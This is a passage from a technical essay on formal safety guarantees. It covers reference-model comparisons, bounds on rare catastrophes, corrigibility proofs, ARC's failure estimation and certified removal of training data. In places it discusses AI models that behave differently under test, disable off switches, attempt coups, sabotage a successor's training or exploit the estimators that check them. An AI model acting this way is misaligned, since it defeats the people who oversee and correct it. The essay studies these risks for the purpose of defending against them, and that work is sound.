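
A developer could instead use an existing reference, such as the advice of human doctors. Suppose doctors recommend a dangerous combination of drugs in 2% of cases, and a simple program can recognise the combination. If no efficient distinguisher can find a gap of more than 0.1 percentage points between the model and the doctors, the model must recommend the combination in at least 1.9% of cases, so it cannot meet the definition and be much safer than the doctors.

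A one-sided comparison removes this floor. For example, the copyright definition of Vyas and colleagues limits how much more likely a model may be to produce an output than the safe model is, but not how much less likely. The model may therefore improve on the safe model, but it is not required to.

Supporters can also reply that cryptographic ideals are partial, since they allow leaks such as the length of a message. This reply has limited force, because cryptographers know exactly what their ideals allow, while nobody has a complete list of the mistakes doctors make.

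For a strong optimiser, copying a mediocre reference may be safer than pursuing a nearly correct goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. A powerful system that maximises a slightly wrong score will tend to find the cases where the score is wrong. A system indistinguishable from a flawed reference makes the reference's recognisable mistakes about as often as the reference does, though it also can't be much better than the reference.

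### One use in a million

Suppose a reference model never causes a catastrophe, and the total variation distance between its outputs and the real model's is at most one in a million on each use. The real model could still cause a catastrophe once in a million uses, or 1,000 times on average over a billion independent uses. Keeping the chance of even one below 1% would require a distance of about 10⁻¹¹. A tester would need roughly 300 billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is that low.

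An average over prompts can hide even more. With the same average gap, the model could match the reference on all but one prompt in a million and fail every time on that one, so anyone who found the prompt could cause a catastrophe at will.

The objection works against loose bounds, but cryptographers use much tighter ones. If the gap is 2⁻⁶⁴ per use, the total gap over a billion uses is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Bounding the ratio of the probabilities instead of their difference also helps. If the reference causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁵ per use, and the model makes no outcome more than three times as likely, the risk over a billion uses is at most three in a million. Adding a δ of one in a million per use to that bound would bring the original problem back.

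Such a bound is hard to obtain. Testing can't establish it, and cryptographers derive their bounds from reductions to hard problems, but nobody has such a reduction for the behaviour of a large trained model. A computational guarantee also might not limit harms that no efficient algorithm can recognise, such as a well-hidden vulnerability in a program.

### No key to lengthen

A cryptographer who wants a smaller gap can use a longer key, but a trained model has no corresponding setting. Making it larger or training it for longer produces a different model, usually a more capable one, and no theorem shows that its behaviour will be closer to the ideal.

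The concrete form of a security definition can still express a guarantee for one model, but a developer can't learn from it how to improve that guarantee.

Safeguards around the model may offer something closer to a security parameter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n². Four independent filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would all miss the same attack only once in 10¹². But filters trained on similar data probably miss similar attacks. If one attack in 100,000 defeats every such filter, adding more of them cannot reduce the failure rate below that.

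### Single runs and sets of runs

Some alignment aims don't involve a comparison. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a precise way to sort alignment aims. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run of a system. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace it can produce is in the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because we can judge each run separately.

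A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which whole systems are acceptable, and judging one run may require knowing about others. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of a robot that must take the shortest path to its goal. We can tell from the robot's path whether it arrived, but we need to know what other paths were possible to tell whether it took the shortest. Clarkson and Schneider's main example is *noninterference*, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. To check a run, we compare it with one without those commands.

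Alignment aims fall into both groups:

| Aim | What to examine | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never disables its off switch | Each run separately | One run |
| The model gives the same answer with and without signs of a test | Pairs of runs | Two runs, if the model is deterministic |
| The model causes a catastrophe in fewer than one use in 10¹¹ | All runs and their probabilities | No finite number of runs, with certainty |
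| Nobody can tell the model from a reference | The output distributions of both | A distinguisher with too large an advantage |

Removing some of a system's possible runs can't break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing about the secret. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Similarly, if a developer removes some of a model's possible answers only during tests, the model can behave differently in tests than in use.

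We can verify some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if at most k runs are enough to show any violation, we can place k copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary trace property of the combination. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys later methods for checking and monitoring hyperproperties such as robustness and limits on information flow. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies the side-by-side construction to robustness and fairness in neural networks.

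The property "never disables its off switch" doesn't need a reference model, but comparisons do have a place in alignment. The table leaves out "does what people want" because nobody has defined it well enough to classify.

### Proofs of corrigibility

An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed five requirements: the system should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not press the button itself, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to guarantee these properties without defining human values.

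In Nayebi's one-round game, an assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms that reward, in order of priority, waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are spaced so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a safety term. Nayebi proves that the best policy is then to wait, tell the truth and leave the off switch alone.

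A real system would have to learn these terms and would make mistakes. If ε_model is the largest error in the learned sum and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant falls short of the best policy, then

Pr[failure] ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. Take weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1, a task reward between −1 and 1, and a penalty of 0.5 for irreversible actions. C is then about 0.4. If the assistant plans perfectly and each learned term is wrong by at most 0.0001, the bound is 1.6%. If each may be wrong by 0.01, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

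These errors are worst cases over every possible history. Nayebi's abstract describes the result in terms of mean-squared error, but that is an average, which can be small even when the error is large in rare situations. The theorem therefore needs accuracy that ordinary testing can't establish.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It uses a discount factor γ, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The smallest safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1−γ) times a sum that includes all four safety weights. Since that margin is less than α₄ and the sum is more than 4α₄, γ must be below 1/9. Developers usually choose values near 1 for agents that need to plan ahead. The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. When γ is below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. Real agents might fail much less often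 than the bound allows, but the theorem gives little assurance about long tasks.

Nayebi's approach also shows how narrow a useful target can be. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant may still do net harm unless the person supervising it is vigilant and shutting it down is safe. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already constructed agents that satisfy all five requirements for corrigibility, and it notes a case in which an agent provably meets them but is less corrigible than we would like.

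No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Nayebi also states that a randomized algorithm can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero, which seems too strong. An environment could choose random values for the variables in a logical formula, and an agent could misbehave exactly when those values made the formula true. Deciding whether the probability of misbehavior is zero would then settle whether the formula has a solution, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no efficient algorithm. Random runs can estimate the probability, but they can easily miss a single bad case.

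### Estimating rare failures from the weights

ARC hopes to find such rare cases without waiting for them to happen. It aims to estimate, for example, the probability that a model will attempt a coup or sabotage its successor's training. In the plan the ARC member describes, researchers would identify structure as it forms in the model during training, use that structure to improve the estimate, and train the model until the estimate was low enough.

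The estimate must be *mechanistic*, which roughly means it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers at random and find that 530 do. Ordinary sampling gives 53%. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that even and odd are equally common and that the results for different numbers are unrelated. It then uses the 1,000 checks to correct its estimates for only those 1,000 numbers, which gives an overall share of about 50.000003%.

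This caution is appropriate for a model that training has optimised to look good on samples. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple neural networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because their weights aren't random. An ARC member says the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to correct an estimate. If someone had deliberately scrambled a model, analysing the finished weights could be hopeless, so ARC wants to observe training.

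The result would be an estimate based on plausible assumptions, not a proof. Training against it could also favour models that exploit its errors, so it would have to be accurate even for models optimised to fool it. ARC's approach doesn't need a reference model, but it needs a definition of the behaviour to prevent or reward. The ARC member calls this definition the most neglected part of the agenda. Defining a coup is probably easier than defining good behaviour in general.

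### Proof against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees about what happens in the world, not only about a model's outputs. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect.

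*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). Even "never give harmful advice" is difficult to specify, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who receives it. The paper acknowledges that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence, and suggests instead proving that the system is safe for every behaviour in a set of possible ones. However, if the set is broad enough to include someone who would misuse any advice, the system may be unable to say anything useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology.

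Mistakes in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof of safety over n steps then supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes a million steps, the confidence is about 37%.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on identifying specific threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that writing them down lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is an advantage,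 but the assumptions may still be false.

Their case is stronger for narrow properties that don't require a theory of human values. They suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

Later work has moved in this direction. ARIA, a British research funding agency, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped plans to develop specialised AI for this because general models were improving faster than expected. By May 2026, his successor Ammann considered timely international agreement on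 gatekeepers less likely, as he wrote in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme now focuses on tools for verifying software, starting with cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

Ammann expects AI agents to do more of the proof-finding, which leaves people to check the specifications and assumptions. Engineers can write a precise specification for a firewall, although they may still overlook an attack. Specifying what counts as harmful advice, as an assistant that advises millions of people would require, is much closer to the problem Aaronson described.

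## Whether removal of training data can be certified

When someone's data must be removed from a trained model, the ideal result is easy to state. It is the model that training would have produced without those data. Anyone with the remaining data and enough computing power can build that model and compare it with the result of the removal. Of the attempts to apply the cryptographic template to machine learning, work on data removal is the most complete, with precise definitions, practical algorithms, and proofs that connect them.

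The demand for certified removal comes partly from privacy law. The European Union and California let people have their data deleted, which leaves open what should happen to models already trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a photo-storage company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, as well as the models it had derived from users' data. Retraining a large model after every request can take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

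Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term *machine unlearning* in 2015 for methods that remove the influence of training data with less computation than retraining without it. They required the result to be identical to that of retraining, which they could achieve only for highly structured problems. In 2019, Antonio Ginart and colleagues required only that the distribution of possible results be close to the distribution retraining would give, with closeness defined much as in differential privacy.

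### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned this idea into a definition that many later papers use or adapt. Let A be a randomized training algorithm, D a dataset and x an example in it. A removal mechanism M takes the trained model A(D), the data and x, and returns a new model. M performs *(ε, δ)-certified removal* if, for every D, every x and every set T of possible models,

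Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped.

The reference object is the *retrained model*, A(D without x). The observer can be any algorithm, with unlimited computing power and knowledge of every training example, including x. It has white-box access, since T can be any set of parameter values, but it sees only the one model released after the removal. Guo and colleagues mostly use ε = 1, which lets an observer that starts from even odds guess correctly up to 73% of the time.

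The definition doesn't require removal to be fast or the resulting model to be accurate. Retraining from scratch satisfies it with ε = 0, and so does a model that ignores its training data. A removal method is therefore only interesting if it is much faster than retraining and leaves a useful model.

Differential privacy compares the original model A(D) with A(D without x), so training has to hide every person's influence before anyone requests removal. A removal mechanism M runs after a request and can target the example to be removed. If A is differentially private, M can return the model unchanged, so private training implies certified removal. The converse fails. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. It isn't private, but deleting an example from its list removes that example's influence completely.

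Getting close to the retrained model's parameters isn't enough to hide that a removed example was used in training. Suppose a linear model has a separate weight for each training example, and training leaves that weight at zero unless the example is present. If a removal method shrinks the weight only to 0.0001, anyone who reads it knows that the example was there.

### One Newton step

Guo and colleagues' method applies to linear models, which training fits by minimising a convex loss. At the minimum w\*, the slopes contributed by all the examples cancel. Taking one example away upsets the balance. Let L′ be the loss on the remaining data, ∇L′(w\*) its gradient at the old solution, and H its matrix of second derivatives there. The method moves to

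w⁻ = w\* − H⁻¹ ∇L′(w\*).

This is one step of Newton's method, which treats the loss as a quadratic and jumps to the bottom of it.

Take the problem of fitting a single number w to the data 2, 4 and 9 by minimising the sum of squared errors. The solution is the mean, 5. To delete 9:

1. The remaining loss is (w − 2)² + (w − 4)².
2. Its slope at w = 5 is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8.
3. Its second derivative is 4 everywhere.
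4. The Newton step gives 5 − 8/4 = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4.

The answer is the same as retraining gives, because the loss is exactly quadratic. This is true of least-squares regression in general, so the method achieves ε = 0 there without noise.

Even this perfect removal protects only against an observer who never saw the earlier model. Someone who saw both means, and knows that the number of data points fell from three to two, can compute 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9 and recover the deleted value. The certificate does not cover this leak, since retraining would have revealed the value too.

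Logistic regression is different because the curvature of its loss changes with w. In the simplest case, the model has one parameter, w, and predicts a yes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). With three yeses and one no, the best w is ln 3, or about 1.099, which predicts 75%. If we delete one yes, retraining gives ln 2, or about 0.693, which predicts 67%. The Newton step uses the curvature at the old solution and gives 0.654. An observer who knows the remaining data can tell that 0.654 did not come from retraining.

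The error shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With 300 yeses and 100 noes, deleting one yes leaves w wrong by only about 0.000003. Guo and colleagues bound the leftover gradient, which is zero only for the exact retrained solution. With n examples it is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C limits the gradient of any one example's loss, γ limits how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)).

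### Noise that hides the remainder

Even a small leftover gradient can reveal information about the removed data through its direction. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term b·w to the loss during the original training, where b is a noise vector that the developer keeps secret. Suppose the Newton step leaves a gradient u, so that ∇L′(w⁻) + b = u. Then ∇L′(w⁻) + (b − u) = 0, so w⁻ is exactly the model that retraining would have produced with noise b − u instead of b. If u is small compared with the typical size of b, the two noise vectors are almost equally likely, and an observer can't tell whether the model came from removal or retraining.

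With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the guarantee holds if the leftover gradient is no larger than σε/c, where δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. The developer can add up the gradient bounds from successive removals and retrain when the total exceeds σε/c.

A developer who chose σ = 10 and ε = 1 has a budget of 2.3. With λ = 0.01 and 10,001 examples, the worst-case bound is 1 per removal, so the developer could remove only two examples. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data. In their test on handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case one, which allows correspondingly more removals, but it was still far above the true leftover gradient. Oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove because each had a large influence on the model.

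Their largest test used a million photographs of scenes. A network trained on public images turned each photograph into a list of features, and only the linear classifiers that used those features were trained on the million photographs. Preparing these classifiers for more than 10,000 removals lowered their accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

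One approach when no public data are available is to train the feature network with differential privacy and apply the Newton step only to the final layer. With ε at about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a fully private network.

### How many examples can go

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines the *deletion capacity* as the largest number of training examples that can be deleted while the model's expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible.

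They also change the reference object slightly. Guo and colleagues compare the model after deletion with one from the noisy training algorithm, so the original model has to contain noise even if nobody asks for a deletion. Sekhari and colleagues train without noise and add it only when they delete. Their reference is a retrained model put through the deletion procedure with an empty list of requests, so it has the same kind of noise.

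For smooth convex losses, with n training examples and d parameters, their method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) examples, while differentially private training allows only about n/√d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 10,000 parameters trained on a million examples could have 100,000 examples deleted with their method and 10,000 with differentially private training.

The difference comes from how large a change the noise must mask. Removing m examples changes the solution by about m/n, and in private training the noise must mask all of that change. The Newton step first removes most of it, leaving an error of about m²/n². Adding noise to d parameters reduces accuracy in proportion to √d times the size of the noise. Keeping √d · m/n below a constant therefore limits m to about n/√d for private training, while keeping √d · m²/n² below a constant limits m to about n/d^(1/4)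 with the Newton step.

No method can delete everything and stay accurate, even by retraining. Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, half of which came up heads. Deleting 200 of the heads and retraining gives an estimate of 300/800, or 37.5%, which is less accurate even though the removal is perfect. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems the capacity is therefore at most a fixed fraction (less than 1) of n.

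Their method doesn't need the training data at deletion time, but it must keep the matrix of second derivatives, which has d² entries, or 100 million for 10,000 parameters and 10¹⁸ for a billion. Their title refers to this need to store information about the data in order to delete them. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, prove that for certain convex losses, a method that keeps only the model can't do better than the n/√d of private training. They still prefer such methods when privacy matters, because stored statistics can leak in a breach.

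### Removal with only the model and the forget set

Many popular unlearning methods for neural networks use only the trained model and the *forget set*, meaning the examples to remove. They train the model to do worse on those examples. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that no method of this kind can have a general certificate.

Suppose a learner takes numbers labelled positive or negative and returns the smallest number labelled positive as its threshold. It returns 3 whether the positive examples are 3, 5 and 20 or 3, 18 and 20. If someone then deletes the 3, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 18 in the second. But the removal method receives the same input in both cases, a model with threshold 3 and a request to delete 3. It must therefore produce the same distribution of outputs, which can't be close to both retraining results.

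Radić and colleagues measure closeness with Rényi divergence, but the argument is simplest with δ = 0. Suppose the reference output lands near the correct threshold 99% of the time. A single distribution can't put more than half its probability near each of two distant thresholds, so for one of the datasets it misses at least 50% of the time, while the reference misses at most 1%. The ratio is at least 50, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If a million datasets shared the same model but had different thresholds after the deletion, ε would have to be at least about 13.8. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard way of training a linear classifier, the correct answers can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε covers all datasets unless the method gives up accuracy.

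A deletion method can work without a separate copy of the training data if the model has memorised enough of it. If the model's parameters contained the whole dataset, for example, the method could read it and retrain without the deleted examples. Radić and colleagues calculate how much a model must retain. Suppose the threshold learner receives 1,000 examples out of a million possible ones. Its threshold carries about 10 bits of information about them, but to support the deletion of any 100 examples, the model must hold on the order of 1,000 bits. Ordinary training discards this information, so a developer who wants certified deletion without keeping the data would have to design the model to retain it.

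### Deep networks

The proofs so far depend on convexity. A convex loss with a penalty on large weights has a single minimum, so the retrained model is a single point, and a small gradient shows that the current model is near it. A deep network's loss has many minima, so retraining may end in a different one, and a small gradient may only mean that the model is in a flat region elsewhere. The matrix H can also have directions of negative curvature, in which a Newton step moves towards a maximum. Guo and colleagues list non-convex models as unsupported by their method.

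One response is to modify the step. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method from 2024 by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H. If λ is large enough, every direction curves upwards and the step is well defined. The method then needs an upper bound Δ on the distance between its result and the minimiser that retraining would find, and it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

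σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

to every parameter. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8Δ. That sounds modest, but in a network with a million parameters the noise vector as a whole is about 4,800 times as long as Δ. Unless Δ is tiny, the noise ruins the network.

Δ tends to be large when the deletions aren't random. If people from one country all exercise a new right at once, or most requests concern one sensitive topic, the remaining data differ systematically from the original. In Guo and Cao's experiments with a small image classifier, the unlearned model fell further behind the retrained one as this difference grew. They propose taking several shorter Newton steps, each confined to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable. Their bound on the final gradient is the gradient's size at the original model plus a term for each step. This limits how much the error can grow but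 doesn't by itself prove that the steps approach the retrained model.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses *noisy fine-tuning*, which continues training the network on the remaining data while adding noise. The proof compares fine-tuning the original model with fine-tuning a model that never saw the forget set. Because the fine-tuning uses no deleted data, the post-processing property ensures that it can't make the two models easier to tell apart, and the noise in each step makes them harder to tell apart. The proof doesn't require a convex loss or smooth activation functions. The noise again reduces accuracy, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) aims to limit this loss by adding noise to one part of the parameter space at a time.

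### Why a universal certificate amounts to retraining

A certificate that holds however the developer trained the model would be very convenient. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that it would also be nearly worthless. Gunn uses a generous definition, in which the reference can be the output of any algorithm that sees only the remaining data. Suppose a removal method U meets this definition for every training algorithm at once. The proof compares two situations:

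1. Take any training algorithm A, a dataset S and a forget set F. Choose an extra example x\* that is not in S.
2. Define a strange training algorithm B. If its data contain x\*, B returns a blank model with every parameter set to zero. Otherwise it does the same as A.
3. Train B on S and remove F. U starts from a properly trained model, and its output must be close to a reference that depends only on S without F.
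4. Train B on S plus x\*, then remove F and x\*. U starts from a blank model, but the remaining data are the same, so its output must be close to the same reference.

U therefore gives nearly the same result whether it starts from a trained model or a blank one. If that result is accurate, running U on a blank model trains an accurate model from scratch with the same amount of compute. Gunn notes that for existing methods with such general proofs, there is no proof that the resulting model is accurate, and suspects that these methods are essentially retraining the model when their certificates hold.

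The argument is strongest when ε is small. The two outputs are each close to the reference, so with δ = 0 their probabilities can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.2, and the trained model hardly affects the output. At ε = 5 it is about 22,000, which is large enough for the trained model to help considerably, but a certificate with ε = 5 is also a weak guarantee. The argument doesn't affect the Newton-step method, because that method's proof relies on training having found the minimum of a particular convex loss.

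### Predicting the retrained model's answers

Gunn's own scheme predicts what the retrained model would do on a particular question, rather than producing a new model. For example, it can predict how likely the model would be to generate a certain picture if one artist's work had not been in the data.

Each training example gets a number that is 0 if training uses it fully and 1 if training ignores it. The model's answer is a function f of these numbers. The task is to predict f when the numbers for the forget set are 1, using what we can learn near the point where all the numbers are 0. A Taylor series does this, but for n examples its second-order term alone has n² coefficients. Gunn avoids computing them by running the training algorithm many times, each time shifting all the numbers slightly in a random direction and tracking the derivatives along it. Each run gives a random summary,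 or *sketch*, of all the coefficients, and averaging over the runs gives an estimate of f for any small forget set. The developer doesn't need to know the question or the forget set in advance.

The method relies on an assumption called *stability*, under which the Taylor coefficients shrink faster than exponentially as the order rises. Earlier methods with guarantees for deep learning replaced the real network with a simplified model, usually one in which the effects of separate examples add up. Their error can't fall below that of the simplified model, whereas more computation can make the error of Gunn's method as small as desired.

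With the constants in the proof, that computation requires about 80,000 modified training runs, and storage of all their results, to reach a relative error of 0.1 with 99% confidence. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Gunn tested the scheme with 500 runs on microgpt, a minimal language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names, and predicted its loss on the name "max" after removing all 18 names containing an "x". The predictions improved when they included higher-order terms, and the coefficients shrank as the assumption requires. Gunn calls the experiments extremely minimal, and didn't study how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset.

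The stored sketches also depend on the deleted examples, so a developer who answers questions this way hasn't erased anything. Gunn warns that data deletion in this sense does not fully solve unlearning and can harm privacy if applied naively.

### Many deletions in a row

Deletion requests arrive over time, and each update starts from the previous model. Guo and colleagues show that their bound on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of removals. Huang and Canonne prove a similar result for a broad class of methods that store no side information. If each of k requests has a guarantee of ε, the final model has a weaker guarantee of kε, so ten requests with ε = 0.5 give a final ε of 5.

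Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ask in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* how many Newton steps per deletion keep this error under control when a developer deletes examples one at a time until a fixed share of the data is gone. The answer depends on whether the certificate is *pointwise*, covering each released model separately, or *pathwise*, covering an observer who collects the whole series. It also depends on whether the developer may keep an unpublished, noise-free version of the model for the next update or must start from the noisy published one.

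| | Developer keeps a noise-free version | Developer keeps only the published model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise certificate | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Pathwise certificate | 2 steps | 3 steps |

A pathwise certificate for T releases needs about √T times as much noise for the same approximation error, or 100 times as much for 10,000 deletions. An additional Newton step can more than offset this increase, because each step roughly squares a small error, reducing 0.001 to about 0.000001.

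These results apply to convex models with a penalty on large weights, in which the number of parameters is proportional to the number of examples. They hold for almost all datasets drawn from a certain statistical model, which is a weaker guarantee than Guo and colleagues' definition, which covers every dataset. Even the pathwise certificate guarantees only that the series reveals about as much as a series of retrained models with the same noise would. Comparing successive retrained models can still expose what changed, as it did with the means 5 and 3.

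### What certificates now reach

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, point out that after many deletions a service's stored numbers can drift from the true statistics of the remaining data. The service may then solve its stored equations perfectly and still release a model that is too far from the retrained one. Before each release, their software computes a strict upper limit on that distance, including rounding errors. In tests on sequences of deletions, it blocked models that would have passed a check of the stored equations alone. For the reason Guo and colleagues gave, a limit on distance doesn't by itself make the models indistinguishable, but a developer can use it as Δ to calculate how much noise to add.

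Zhao and colleagues fitted a least-squares model to features from a frozen network of 3 billion parameters. Only the least-squares model learns from data that people may withdraw, so only it needs a certificate. This arrangement is practical for a company that adapts a public model to its customers' records. It does not help an author whose book was in the frozen network's original training data, because that network keeps whatever it learned from the book.

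Researchers have extended certificates for convex models to more complicated settings. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) proves a certificate for devices that train a shared model without a central server, and leaves non-convex models to future work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports progress in relaxing the assumptions for deep networks but still treats large-scale deep models as a barrier. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as poorly understood.

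A developer can get an exact guarantee for a deep network by planning for deletions before training. A method called SISA splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Deleting an example then means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. Sosnin and colleagues note that this splitting may make the combined model less accurate. Their own method certifies individual predictions instead. It computes limits on the values each parameter could have reached if training had left out up to a given number of examples. If a prediction is the same for all parameter values within those limits, removing up to that many examples could not have changed it.

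## Whether the retrained model is the right ideal

With small models, researchers can test an unlearning method by retraining without the forget set and trying to tell the retrained model from the unlearned one. Most methods for deep networks fail this test, although failing does not always mean that the removed data left traces. Some researchers also doubt that a model that passed would give people what they want from deletion.

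### Telling the two models apart

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turn the comparison into a game modelled on the chosen-plaintext game:

1. The adversary, who knows the training and unlearning algorithms, chooses a training set.
2. The challenger trains a model on it and gives the adversary this original model.
3. The adversary chooses the forget set.
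4. The challenger applies the unlearning method to the original model. It also trains a control model from scratch without the forget set.
5. The challenger gives the adversary the unlearned model and the control in random order.
6. The adversary says which is which.

A method achieves *computational unlearning* if every efficient adversary guesses correctly with probability at most negligibly above one half. The game has a white-box and a black-box version.

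Brimhall and colleagues played the game with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on 50,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They tested four unlearning methods. Three have no formal guarantee: one trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set, one reverses the training updates that involved the forget set, and one shrinks the weights that carry the most information about the forget set. The fourth, certified deep unlearning, is Zhang and colleagues' noisy version of the Newton step.

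The adversary used two scores. One comes from *membership inference*, an attack that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. Developers often tune unlearning methods to defeat this attack. Methods without guarantees usually overcorrected, so the forgotten pictures scored as less likely to be training data than they would for a model that had never been trained on them. The other score measures how far a model's predictions on the forget set differ from the original model's. Unlearned models' predictions were usually closer to the original's than the control's were.

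In 128 trials per setting, each with a new random forget set, the adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size, and more often as the sets grew. It was always right when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 pictures, and also against certified deep unlearning with forget sets of 1,000 pictures, at all five noise levels tested.

Some unlearning methods would fail regardless of the adversary's skill. If a method is deterministic, the adversary can run it on the original model and see which of the two models matches the result. The check fails only if retraining produces exactly the same model, in which case the adversary has to guess. If that happens with probability p, the adversary wins with probability 1 − p/2, and for a neural network trained from a random starting point, p is practically zero. If training is deterministic too, the adversary can also do the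 retraining, so the unlearning method must reproduce the retrained model exactly, as deleting examples from a nearest-neighbour classifier's list does.

Brimhall and colleagues count certified deep unlearning as a deterministic method, but it adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The evidence against this method is experimental.

They also prove that a model that adds differentially private noise to its answers and then ignores deletion requests passes the black-box game only if ε and δ are negligible. The adversary may ask to delete the whole training set, so the model would have to be indistinguishable from an untrained one. The hybrid argument led to the same conclusion about privacy for statistics.

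### What holding the original model adds

An adversary can win this game every time against a method that removes data perfectly. Suppose the forget set has no effect on training, so that training with or without it produces the same distribution of models. A method that returns the original model unchanged then achieves certified removal with ε = 0 and δ = 0. The adversary has the original model, so it wins by recognising it. But it learns nothing about the forget set from the returned model, because the forget set had no effect on training.

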